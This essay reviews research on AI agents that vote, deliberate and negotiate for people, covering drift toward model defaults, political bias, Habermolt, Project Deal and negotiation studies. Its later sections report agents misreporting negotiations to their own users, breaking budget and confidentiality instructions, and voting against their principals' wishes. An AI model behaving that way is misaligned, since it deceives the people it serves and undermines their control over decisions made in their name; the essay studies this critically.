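Suppose the model scores the roof repair at 45 for the first five years, when the member is paying for it, and at 60 for each of the five later periods. It scores no repair at 55 for the first period and 50 for each later one. The repair is 10 points behind in the first period and 10 ahead in each of the others, so the agent votes for it if α + α² + α³ + α⁴ + α⁵ is more than 1, which is true when α is above about 0.51.

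The other method used only a short-term and a long-term score:

U(α) = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long.

In this formula, α has the opposite meaning. Setting it to 1 makes the formula ignore the long term altogether, whereas the same setting makes the discounting formula as far-sighted as possible, with all 30 years counting equally. The paper's charts average both methods at each value of α, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the scales first, though they don't say so.

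One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, compared with 75 and 50 without it. If α is the weight on the short term, the totals are 70 − 15α with universal healthcare and 50 + 25α without it, so she votes yes if α is less than half.

For another voter, Margaret, the weight α makes no difference. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she is a staunch Republican who believes in self-reliance. But it scored the pension as better for her in both the short term (85 against 50) and the long term (90 against 40), so her simulated vote is yes at every value of α. Her vote changed because GPT-4o was asked what would benefit her instead of how she would vote. Several of the prompts defined benefit in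 terms such as money, relationships and career, which give little weight to a principle she would uphold even if it left her worse off.

### Drift towards the model default

The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model default, with the welfare scores weighted towards the long term.

| | Predicted vote | Estimated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
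| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

When asked about voters' interests instead of their preferences, all four models gave answers closer to their own views, which on these policies were more often liberal than conservative. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Claude Haiku's result reversed, as it predicted that 46 percent of voters would support the policy but judged it to be in the interest of 92 percent.

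A model that scored almost any proposal as beneficial would produce some of this drift without having a political opinion. The opposite wordings help to check for that. When the proposal was to reduce immigration, which every model opposed by default, agreement with the default still rose from about 70 to 88 percent. Claude Sonnet moved towards its default on 10 of the 13 contested statements it opposed, so a tendency to score proposals as beneficial does not explain most of its drift.

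When GPT-4o mini predicted voters' interests instead of their preferences, its answers mostly drifted towards yes. Its agreement with its default view rose on all 11 contested statements it supported by default and fell on almost all of the nine it opposed. On genetically modified food, it rated a ban as good for about 97 percent of voters and permission as good for all of them. An agent this weak should not be used to estimate anyone's interests.

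The defaults were not always coherent. Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage and also opposed keeping it where it was or lowering it.

### Better judgment or the model's own opinion

On the policies with expert consensus, estimating interests generally moved votes towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 points and Claude Haiku's by 4. GPT-4o's also rose by about 4 points when the published figures for both wordings are averaged, while GPT-4o mini moved away from the experts.

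The researchers read this as a trade-off in which a trustee is better informed on settled questions but more biased on open ones. Their design can't establish that the trustee is better informed. Of the models' 40 default votes on the consensus policies, 39 already matched the experts, so a model that ignored the biographies and voted its own opinion for everyone would move towards the experts on these policies and towards its default on the contested ones. A model with excellent judgment about each voter's welfare could produce the same pattern.

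To distinguish between the two explanations, we could test policies on which the default is wrong, or policies that clearly help some voters and hurt others, where good judgment should produce different votes for different people. The near-unanimous results are discouraging on this last point. Three of the four models judged universal healthcare to be in the interest of every voter in the sample, including the six with incomes over $200,000, some of whom would surely pay more in tax than they gained. The models often gave the same answer whether they were asked about society, as in the default prompt, or about one person, as in the trustee prompts.

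Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of whether an agent has served its principal. Climate scientists can be right about emissions even if limiting them puts a coal miner out of work. Most economists favour free trade for a country as a whole, but it may hurt someone who works in a factory protected by tariffs. An agent that considered only that worker's interests might have to vote against the consensus.

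A similar objection applies to calling the drift on contested policies "bias". A government pension probably would help a poor voter in bad health, whatever the model's general leaning on pensions. Some of the drift on pensions, housing and healthcare could therefore reflect correct estimates of who benefits. That explanation is weaker for eating less meat, which three of the models rated as being in every voter's interest.

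### Whose votes changed most

Republicans account for all of the net drift. The 43-point shift among the 36 Republicans in the sample adds about 15 points to overall agreement with the default. Independents add less than one point and Democrats subtract about two, for a total rise of about 14. The gap between the parties fell from 73 points to 24, so an assembly of these agents would disagree far less than the people it represented.

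Voters with incomes under $50,000 moved by 22 points and those above $100,000 by 5. The paper doesn't report party and income together, so some of the income effect may come from low-income Republicans. On the consensus policies, agreement with the experts also rose most among Republicans, from 68 to 87 percent, and low-income voters, from 79 to 88 percent.

Part of the Republican shift may have come from models stereotyping Republicans when predicting their preferences. When Qi and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 only a voter's gender, it assigned all the men to one party and all the women to the other, a gap 18 times the real one. If the models in the simulation also made Republicans too uniform, estimating their interests would have corrected a mistake as well as overriding a preference. Data on how real Republicans vote would show how much of the shift came from each.

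A model's politics can also affect its predictions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models predict the votes of actual members and found a centre-left lean. Anthis and colleagues cite work in which agents with assigned political positions moved back towards the model's own during a debate. The predicted votes that serve as the simulation's baseline therefore already include some of this bias, so the model's opinions could have a larger effect than the table shows.

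The larger model of each pair changed its votes more when it switched to estimating interests. On contested policies the gap was 15 points for Claude Sonnet against 13 for Claude Haiku, and 20 for GPT-4o against 10 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at taking on a particular voter's outlook, which would make their predictions differ more from their defaults. They also cite evidence that larger models have stronger biases. Two pairs are too few to decide between these explanations, and the difference between the Claude models was only two points. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews conflicting research on bias, with one study reporting that political bias grows with model size and another that size doesn't predict it.

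### What invented voters leave out

Nobody can ask Margaret whether she would have voted against the pension, or whether she would have been glad to have it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not validate either the predicted votes or the estimates of people's interests.

The test is also circular, because a model wrote the opinions that the models then had to predict. The biography of Carlos, a 29-year-old Democrat, mentions his passion for immigration reform and equal opportunity, which largely reveals his vote on two of the contested policies. Real people's opinions are less consistent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million such personas with six open models and found that simulated votes moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election with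 free-form biographies, the Democrats won every state. Fulay and his co-authors may have limited this effect by fixing each voter's party in advance, but their biographies were also free-form.

As of late 2026, the models are several generations old. The whole experiment cost about $500, so repeating it with current models would be cheap, but nobody appears to have published a replication.

A replication with real people would be harder. Researchers could compare the predicted votes with actual ones, but they would need another standard for judging the estimates of people's interests. The paper proposes checking whether people endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understand the trade-off. Their endorsement might show only that the agent was persuasive, as with some of Fell's participants. Researchers would at least have to record people's views beforehand and ask again some months later.

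The closest study with real voters does not measure their welfare. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) studied 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes, immigration and climate policy, told it how much each issue mattered to that person, and asked which party the person should vote for. They compared its advice with people's actual votes and with a simple formula that picks the party closest to a person's views, using experts' ratings of the parties. The formula provides an independent standard, which the American simulation lacks.

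Gemini's advice matched the formula's result for just under 70 percent of people. For just over half, its advice was closer to their stated views than their own vote was, and for about 12 percent it was further away. The gain was 32 percent larger for people with the least education than for those with the most. For voters like these, an agent that departs from their usual choice may serve them better by their own standards, at least on three issues.

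The advice also leaned to the right. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of people, although only 15 percent had voted for it. The formula recommended the party to about 20 percent, so people's stated views account for roughly 5 of the 14 extra percentage points and the model for the other 9. Gemini's mistake was mostly to choose the wrong party on the political right. An agent that voted on individual motions might make fewer mistakes of this kind, since it would not have to reduce several opinions to one choice of party.

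### Where the defaults lie now

The direction of any drift depends on the default, and newer research suggests that a model has more than one. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before an election, and all of them came out centre-left. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then voted on 48 real referendums based on official summaries. In these votes, most of the eight agreed with the centrist parties more often than with any others, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

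Two of the models usually voted against change. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Mistral gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages only half the time. The American simulation measured defaults with one-sentence statements, so its drift towards liberal positions might not carry over to detailed motions. In the cooperative, a model that agrees with a general statement in favour of maintenance could still vote against a specific repair at its proposed price.

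Models look more neutral when a test lets them write freely than when it forces them to choose. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish election issues. Most of the models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the issues, while Grok mostly argued for the proposition on 50.

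An agent that has to vote must pick a candidate and can't offer a balanced essay instead. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by the design studio Convovo, which required two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92 percent of the time. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

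*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) supports that objection. Just before the midterms, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But a model that hedges in conversation can still lean heavily one way when it must pick. The forced choice is closer than conversation to a delegate's job, though a delegate would normally know something about its principal. The objection is also a good argument for letting delegates abstain.

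Readers notice political leanings in ordinary answers too. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated responses from leading models. Liberals approved of every model's responses more than conservatives did, except Grok's, with large differences between issues. Training can reduce such leanings but has not removed them. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason from a person's profile to their political opinions. This brought the models' answers closer to people's actual opinions, but some bias remained.

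Defaults can also change when a company updates its model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with two versions of Grok. For users who presented themselves as strongly liberal, the average stance among answers that took a position fell from above 9 on the audit's scale with Grok 3 in February to below 5 with Grok 4.3 in July. Few answers took a position, so the averages are rough. Still, an agent that relies on the default could vote differently after an update even if its principal had changed nothing.

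### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Delegates to Trustees* treats it as a failing of the delegate role, in which a model satisfies a person's wish for agreement and neglects her longer-term interest in accurate information. On that view, a trustee's independence partly corrects the problem.

The comparison confuses what an agent tells its principal with how it votes for her. If the cooperative member believes the roof is sound and her agent has the engineer's report about the rot, it would be sycophantic for the agent to agree with her. If the agent shows her the report and she still instructs it to vote no, following her instruction would not be sycophantic, because the vote is hers to decide. An agent can therefore avoid sycophancy without acting as a trustee, by telling her the facts bluntly and voting as she instructs.

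The one recent audit, by the Algorithms+Elections Project, found a slight pull towards the user. Each participant asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, mostly through what they emphasised. Two AI judges rated the slant, and the results are preliminary. Even a slight pull would matter for a delegate, because the more an agent learned about its principal in order to represent her, the more it might slant the information she needs to correct the agent.

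## Agents observed deliberating and bargaining for people

Users of Habermolt can object to how an agent represents them, unlike the invented voters in a simulation. By the end of May 2026, Low and colleagues had recorded 140 discussions on the platform, in which 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions.

### How an agent decides that it knows enough

A Habermolt user can send her agent to a particular discussion, and the agent first interviews her about the topic. She can also let it find and join discussions on its own, and she sets how often it looks for new ones. Each time, it compares the open discussions with its written memory of her and joins those for which it judges that memory sufficient.

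No fixed rule defines "sufficient", so the language model has to judge whether it has enough information. It has a second chance to hold back when it writes the opinion, because its instructions are to write "I don't have a clear position on this" if the memory gives no clear signal. But the same instructions also require it to open with a clear claim, never use "however" and never present both sides, which pushes the agent towards taking a position even when it is uncertain.

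In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues counted all but one of the agents as having a substantial memory, but they set the threshold at 200 characters. That is shorter than the average prompt in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, and a memory could reach it by listing the user's job and a couple of hobbies.

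Low and colleagues also measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software scored 0.747. These agents presumably used a wider range of models, so Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general converge on such topics.

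The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, against 766 from memory. Users chose whether to be interviewed, and those who did may have had more unusual views to begin with. Similar opinions could also be accurate, since people who join a platform for AI agents may well agree about how to govern AI. A drift towards the model default would produce this pattern, but confirming the drift would require asking users which of the opinions they accept.

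Agents with longer memories, meaning more text about their users, wrote opinions that were very slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). This could be because people who write a lot about themselves are a narrower group, but the length of a memory still can't be used as a sign that the agent knows enough.

A better check might be for the agent to write its opinion twice, once with the memory and once without. If both versions take the same position, either the user agrees with the model's default or the agent is guessing, so the agent should ask her whether she holds that position before it speaks for her.

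The same problem can affect the group's result. Habermolt's agents propose statements for the whole group and rank them, and a voting method that compares the statements in pairs picks the winner. When someone adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking, a position no user or agent chose, until that ranking's agent next runs. Low and colleagues compared the platform's winning statements with ones a model wrote in one step from all the opinions. Two AI judges preferred the platform's winners in 62 and 93 percent of their clear verdicts. But the judges assessed how well a statement fitted what the agents had on file, so a statement could score well even if the agents had misread their users.

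### What an interview can teach an agent

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that models often predicted users' decisions better by asking them open-ended questions than by relying on prompts the users wrote. Answering the questions took users no more mental effort than writing a prompt. The questions were about the task the model would then perform, such as recommending content.

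A general interview about someone's life is less reliable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the transcripts to predict people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and background. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Su, Liu and Hu had an AI interview 46 adults in writing for an hour each. GPT-5 then predicted their choices in 25 dilemmas between competing values or obligations.

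| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers (Park and colleagues) | Dilemmas (Su and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| A model without the interview | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| A model with the interview | 69.4% | 40.0% |

Without the interview, the model had people's demographic details in the first study and no information about them in the second. When Park and colleagues repeated the survey two weeks later, people gave the same answers 79.5 percent of the time. The interview therefore closed almost half the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics alone and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. In the dilemmas, the interview did not improve the model's predictions, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about three points.

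The difference probably comes from the questions. Interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. The dilemmas asked which of two good things a person would give up, and the interviews seldom covered that. Su and colleagues had another model examine the wrong predictions, and in 85 percent of them it found no passage that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. Where a transcript did contain something relevant, the option it favoured matched the person's choice only 35 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the group's most common answer.

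Park and colleagues found the same limit in economic games played for real money. An agent given a player's interview predicted that player's choices no better than one given only the player's demographics.

A vote on the cooperative's roof involves both an attitude and a trade-off. An interview could easily reveal that the member loves the building and worries about money, but it would be much less likely to reveal which matters more to them at 15 euros a month. A longer interview may not help, because Park and colleagues found that a random fifth of the transcript already gave 67.1 percent accuracy on the survey.

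Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the decision itself and ask about past behaviour. They had already tried four fixed questions of this kind, such as one about a forced compromise, and these worked no better than follow-ups that the AI tailored to each person. So the scenario has to resemble the decision more closely than those questions did. An agent might ask the member, "Would you pay 15 euros more a month to avoid a one in five chance of a 4,000-euro bill?" Her answer would be very informative, but the question is nearly the same as the one she would vote on, so answering it takes much of the attention she wanted to save by delegating.

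Questions this close to the decision can also influence it. Low and Duys describe a parent who leans towards a social media ban for children under 15 if her agent asks about their mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An agent could ask both questions and report any conflict between the answers, but it would still choose which questions to ask.

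### Whether people correct their agents

Because interviews are imperfect, Habermolt lets users correct their agents at any time. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, may never have looked, or may have seen no reason to care because the group statements bind nobody. Low and Duys favour the last explanation and doubt that anyone checks an agent when the outcome won't change anything. If they are right, people would correct their agents more often before a vote that could cost them 540 euros.

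Making the option to correct an agent easier to find may not be enough. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that users should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory, and that regulators should stop developers from hiding this option in a settings menu. Habermolt already offers the option and emails users about it every week.

Users who do check may still miss mistakes. In a small study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight of an agent but might not recognise them as they happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for finding errors in an agent's work. The interface made people more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate. Both studies concern agents that do computer tasks, where the errors are matters of fact.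 Users may find it easier to notice that an agent has misstated their own opinion, at least if they had one before reading the agent's version.

In the few corrections made on Habermolt, users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions banned hedging, which probably caused some of the overstatement. Users also added positions that their agents had left out, and one complained that she couldn't understand what her agent had written. When another user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. These examples come from 12 exchanges, about half of them prompted by an email about opinions that the researchers had picked as risky, so they can't show how often agents misrepresent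 people.

A correction also doesn't show the platform whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed her mind. If the cooperative member's agent misread "any rise", its earlier votes may have been wrong too, and the developer may need to fix a fault that affects other members. If she has found a better job and can now afford the repair, the earlier votes were right at the time, and only later ones should change. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is when they make a correction.

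In either case, correcting the memory changes only what the agent writes from then on. Opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are unless the user finds and edits each one, which takes more work the more discussions the agent has joined.

A platform could get better evidence by choosing opinions at random and asking their users, "Is this what you think?" A few hundred answers would give a usable error rate even if nobody returned unprompted. However, users who ignore the question might have worse agents than those who reply.

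Corrections can also make results worse. In *Choose Your Agent*, groups playing a negotiation game with coloured chips did best when the AI acted for them. When it only advised, players changed or ignored its proposed trades, although these created more value for the group than the players' own proposals. When it acted, even players who weren't using it at the time gained 21.6 percent more. But the researchers had given both the player and the AI the exact value of each chip to that player. Correction helps little when an agent already has its principal's exact preferences, whereas in politics those preferences are what an agent is most likely to get wrong.

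### How thirty students taught their agents

Thirty Stanford undergraduates had a stronger reason to teach their agents well, since their class was going to score them. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that the votes would serve as a test. In class, they then talked to Claude about how they vote. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, received a file of their answers and voted on the same ten proposals.

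The teachers expected students to give yes-or-no answers, but many invented other methods. One answered about twenty questions, noticed that they kept returning to topics she had already covered, and asked for ten more that the agent thought she would find hard. Another told Claude to argue with his answers and summarise what it was learning. A third answered only five questions but explained at length which evidence he trusted and where each rule stopped applying. For example, he wanted his reasoning about emissions to extend to deforestation but not to corporate social policy in general.

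A fourth student let Claude choose the questions and then asked what it had assumed about him. Claude replied that he wanted transparency and did not want to restrict anything, a principle he recognised but had never stated. The fifth had Claude read the newsletters she follows and use them to write a "constitution" for her agent. This method relies most on inference, because people also read writers they disagree with.

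On average, the agents matched their students on 62 percent of the proposals. The teachers compared this with the 50 percent expected from guessing, but an agent that knew nothing about the student would be a more useful baseline. In the lottery experiment, such an agent matched 65 percent of people's choices through its defaults alone, so the class result doesn't establish that the teaching helped.

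Two agents matched all ten votes. They belonged to the student who asked for hard questions and the one who asked for a debate, and the teachers think these methods are promising. The 30 agents did better than random guessing overall. If each had a 62 percent chance of matching on each proposal, the chance of two or more perfect scores would be about 1 in 38, and higher if some students were easier to predict than others. If they had all guessed at random, it would have been about 1 in 2,400.

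The students also chose their own methods, so the two successful students might have had clearer or more typical views. The class is a good source of methods to test, but to find out which ones work, a teacher would have to assign them at random and score the agents on many more proposals.

### What yes-or-no answers leave out

The next class put the agents into a simulated legislature with three of the most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could offer them to other agents for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced it. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but could not step in.

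One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens it earned on the other two proposals. The student said this was what he would have wanted, though the teachers say it may have been luck. Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the one proposal that mattered most to its student. Many agents paid other agents to vote the way those agents were already going to vote.

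The agents couldn't have worked out which deals to accept from a list of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the cooperative member opposes the roof repair and favours a new bicycle shed, while a neighbour takes the opposite positions. Their agents could agree that each person will vote against both motions. If this decides the two votes, the member stops the repair but loses the shed. If stopping the repair is worth 8 to her and the shed is worth 2, she gains 6. If those values are reversed, she loses 6, even though her yes-or-no answers are the same.

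She may also refuse some trades whatever she is offered. She might refuse to trade her vote on a motion to evict a tenant, or think it wrong to trade votes at all. At setup, an agent could ask her whether it may trade votes, which motions it must not bargain over, and how she would divide 100 points among the coming motions. The points would partly protect her from her own exaggeration, because giving more to one motion leaves fewer for the rest. They would not protect the other members, who may lose from a trade that suits the two people making it.

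Even a complete list of priorities might not be enough. One student suspected that her agent conceded because she hadn't taught it how strongly she held her views. It may have identified the right vote but abandoned it once other agents started to bargain.

The legislature ran once, using tokens that had no value outside the game. One run can show that an agent may vote against everything its principal wants while she watches, but not how often this would happen. The teachers attribute some of the odd bargaining to the worthless tokens, since real legislators trade over things they care about. An agent has no such stake even when the money is real, so its principal would have to tell it what she cares about.

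### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then traded on the company's Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

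One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had predicted his taste correctly, but he was unlikely to need a second snowboard. The agent didn't know he already had one, which it could have learned by asking a short question.

The company also ran a hidden experiment using four copies of the market, and the employees did not know which one would count. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

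People with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

These comparisons are stronger evidence than the small, self-selected group might suggest. Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared results for the same people and the same items under different models, so the volunteers' enthusiasm can't explain the gap. The exact figures are less certain, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities. Enthusiasm could have affected the satisfaction results, however. Almost half of those asked said they would pay for a similar service, but they worked for the company that made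 the agents and had received $100 to take part.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Instructions mattered much more in *Agentic Interactions*, perhaps because people there wrote them unaided, while Project Deal's interviewer drew out the same kinds of detail from everyone. If so, interviews could reduce the disadvantage of people who write poor instructions, but neither study tested this.

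### Whether people notice a weaker agent

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets without knowing which models had represented them. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

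Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That is a reasonable conclusion from the fairness scores, but there are too few rankings to confirm it. Of the 28 people, 17 ranked the Opus results higher, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 41 to 78 percent. People may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku results, such as getting a book they wanted at a slightly worse price.

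People would find it harder to notice a loss outside an experiment. The participants could compare four versions of the same week, whereas someone who sells one bicycle through one agent sees only the price that agent got. A loss of $2.50 on a $20 item looks like ordinary bargaining unless someone compares many sales. A vote cast by an agent would also be hard to judge on its own, and votes have no prices to compare.

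*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured similar gaps in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. Compared with trades between two strong models, a weaker model facing a stronger one received 7 to 14 percent less as the seller and paid 1 to 2 percent more as the buyer. Some weak agents also broke explicit instructions. One small model agreed to exceed its buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1, the study's strong benchmark. No people took part, so the study could not measure whether people would notice these gaps, and all the models are now old. But better models may not remove the problem, since *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that exploitative patterns in bargaining persisted among leading models.

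Giving an agent a generous budget can also lead the user to pay more. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had larger budgets, and accepted offers once these fell within budget. Some revealed the budget despite instructions to keep it private, and sellers then raised their prices to match.

One remedy is to compare each deal with a theoretical standard instead of with what another agent would have achieved. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses the deal that fully rational bargainers would reach. This distinguishes an agent that gives value away to the other side from one that destroys it through delay or by accepting a deal worse than none. Project Deal had some of both. Haiku's worse prices benefited the other side, and the deals it failed to make may have benefited nobody. The method requires knowing what each side values, which is easier for a supply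 contract than for a vote about a roof.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent could close every deal and still violate all its legal duties to the person it represents. One such duty is to keep that person informed, and a recent experiment suggests that agents can fail to do so even while improving the person's results.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent started with a full written description of its user's preferences and worked alone. In others, it had to learn those preferences by asking the user, played by another model, and could consult the user throughout. Consultation raised the user's payoff by 13.7 percent on average. A conversation at the start produced about half of that gain (7 percent), and there was no gain when the user always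 replied "I'll leave it to you".

The gain came mostly from simple bargaining over a price or a sum of money. In two games where the players divided several goods they valued differently, consultation made no significant difference. Success in those games depends on finding trades that suit both sides, the same task that the students' agents did badly.

As a side effect of consultation, agents more often presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit. The share of negotiations in which this happened rose from about 3 to 17 percent. One user explained that a figure was only a goal and warned the agent against treating it as firmer than that, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such bluffs can be useful as commitments, but they were only weakly related to better results.

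Agents also misreported the negotiation to their own users in about 13 percent of runs. One urged its user to accept an offer, saying the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. These misreports did not improve the user's payoff. Another AI identified them, so the exact rates are uncertain. Pan and colleagues also used simulated users, who may ask more or fewer questions than real ones.

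If real agents do this, asking the principal protects her less than it appears to. She may approve a poor deal because her agent described it wrongly, and the mistake will then look like hers. The platform can reduce this risk by showing her the other side's actual offer, or the text of the motion, next to her agent's summary.

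## What people say they want from a representative

An agent that reports honestly and asks at the right moments may still not be the kind of representative its principal wants. Political scientists have long asked people whether politicians should obey them, and pollsters now ask how much people would let AI do.

### AI that helps and AI that decides

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Slightly fewer people answered each question. For example, 1,040 answered the one on whether they feel they have a say in community decisions. The table shows how support fell as the AI's role grew.

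| Role of the AI | Share in favour | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% | How they would most like community decisions handled |
| Decide on their behalf | 3.7% | The same question |
| Write their arguments | 30.6% | Whether they would be comfortable with it |
| Represent their arguments | 26.6% | The same question |
| Attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% | The same question |

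Only 8.4 percent wanted another person to decide for them, which means much of the resistance is to giving up the decision at all, whether to a person or an AI. The questions also didn't ask what people would want if they had too many votes to decide themselves. Someone with three votes a year can easily prefer to decide each one with an AI's help, but someone with three hundred has to choose between a delegate and not voting on most of them.

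Wording also affects how comfortable people are with an agent. Almost three times as many people were comfortable with an agent representing their arguments at a meeting as with one attending in their place, though the two descriptions mean more or less the same thing. They may have imagined a written statement in the first case and their own absence in the second.

More than a third of participants (36.6 percent) agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. At least nine in ten of them must have chosen an option other than an AI that decides for them. These answers are consistent if they would rather decide for themselves than have AI decide, but prefer AI to politicians.

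Better predictions might not change many minds. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent of respondents said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45 percent agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. A personal delegate casts one vote and doesn't set the rules alone, so these answers don't rule it out. But if most voters used delegates that ran on the same model, there would be little difference between the delegates voting and AI setting the rules.

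Participants recruited online by the Collective Intelligence Project preferred AI help to human help in several areas, including decisions about spending local money (47.8 to 28 percent). The project doesn't present these results as a representative poll, and 67 percent of the participants were under 35. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a German experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people, found the opposite tendency. People who read about public discussions in which AI handled some of the tasks were less willing to take part, and expected lower quality, than those who read about humans doing the same tasks.

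The difference may come from the samples, or people may welcome a private adviser but not an AI that runs the meeting. In the German experiment, people's reactions depended on what they already thought of AI. A platform for AI delegates could therefore attract enthusiasts and put off everyone else, which would bias its results even if every agent represented its user perfectly.

### Whether politicians should obey

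Most surveys about whether representatives should obey the people they represent concern politicians. During a Tea Party-era fight over the American debt ceiling, Pew Research Center asked how members of Congress should vote on a bill that they think is best for the country but most of their constituents oppose. Fifty-five percent of the public said members should vote against it and 38 percent said for it, about the same split as in a 1987 poll. Tea Party Republicans favoured voting against it by 76 to 22 percent, while Democrats were evenly divided.

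In Britain during the Brexit dispute, YouGov found that 63 percent of the public thought MPs should follow their constituents' wishes even against their own judgment. Of the 100 MPs it surveyed, 80 percent thought the reverse. Among Leave voters, 78 percent wanted MPs to follow their constituents' wishes, compared with 57 percent of Remain voters. Leave voters had just won a referendum, and many MPs disagreed with the result, so some of them may have cared less about the principle than about getting Brexit.

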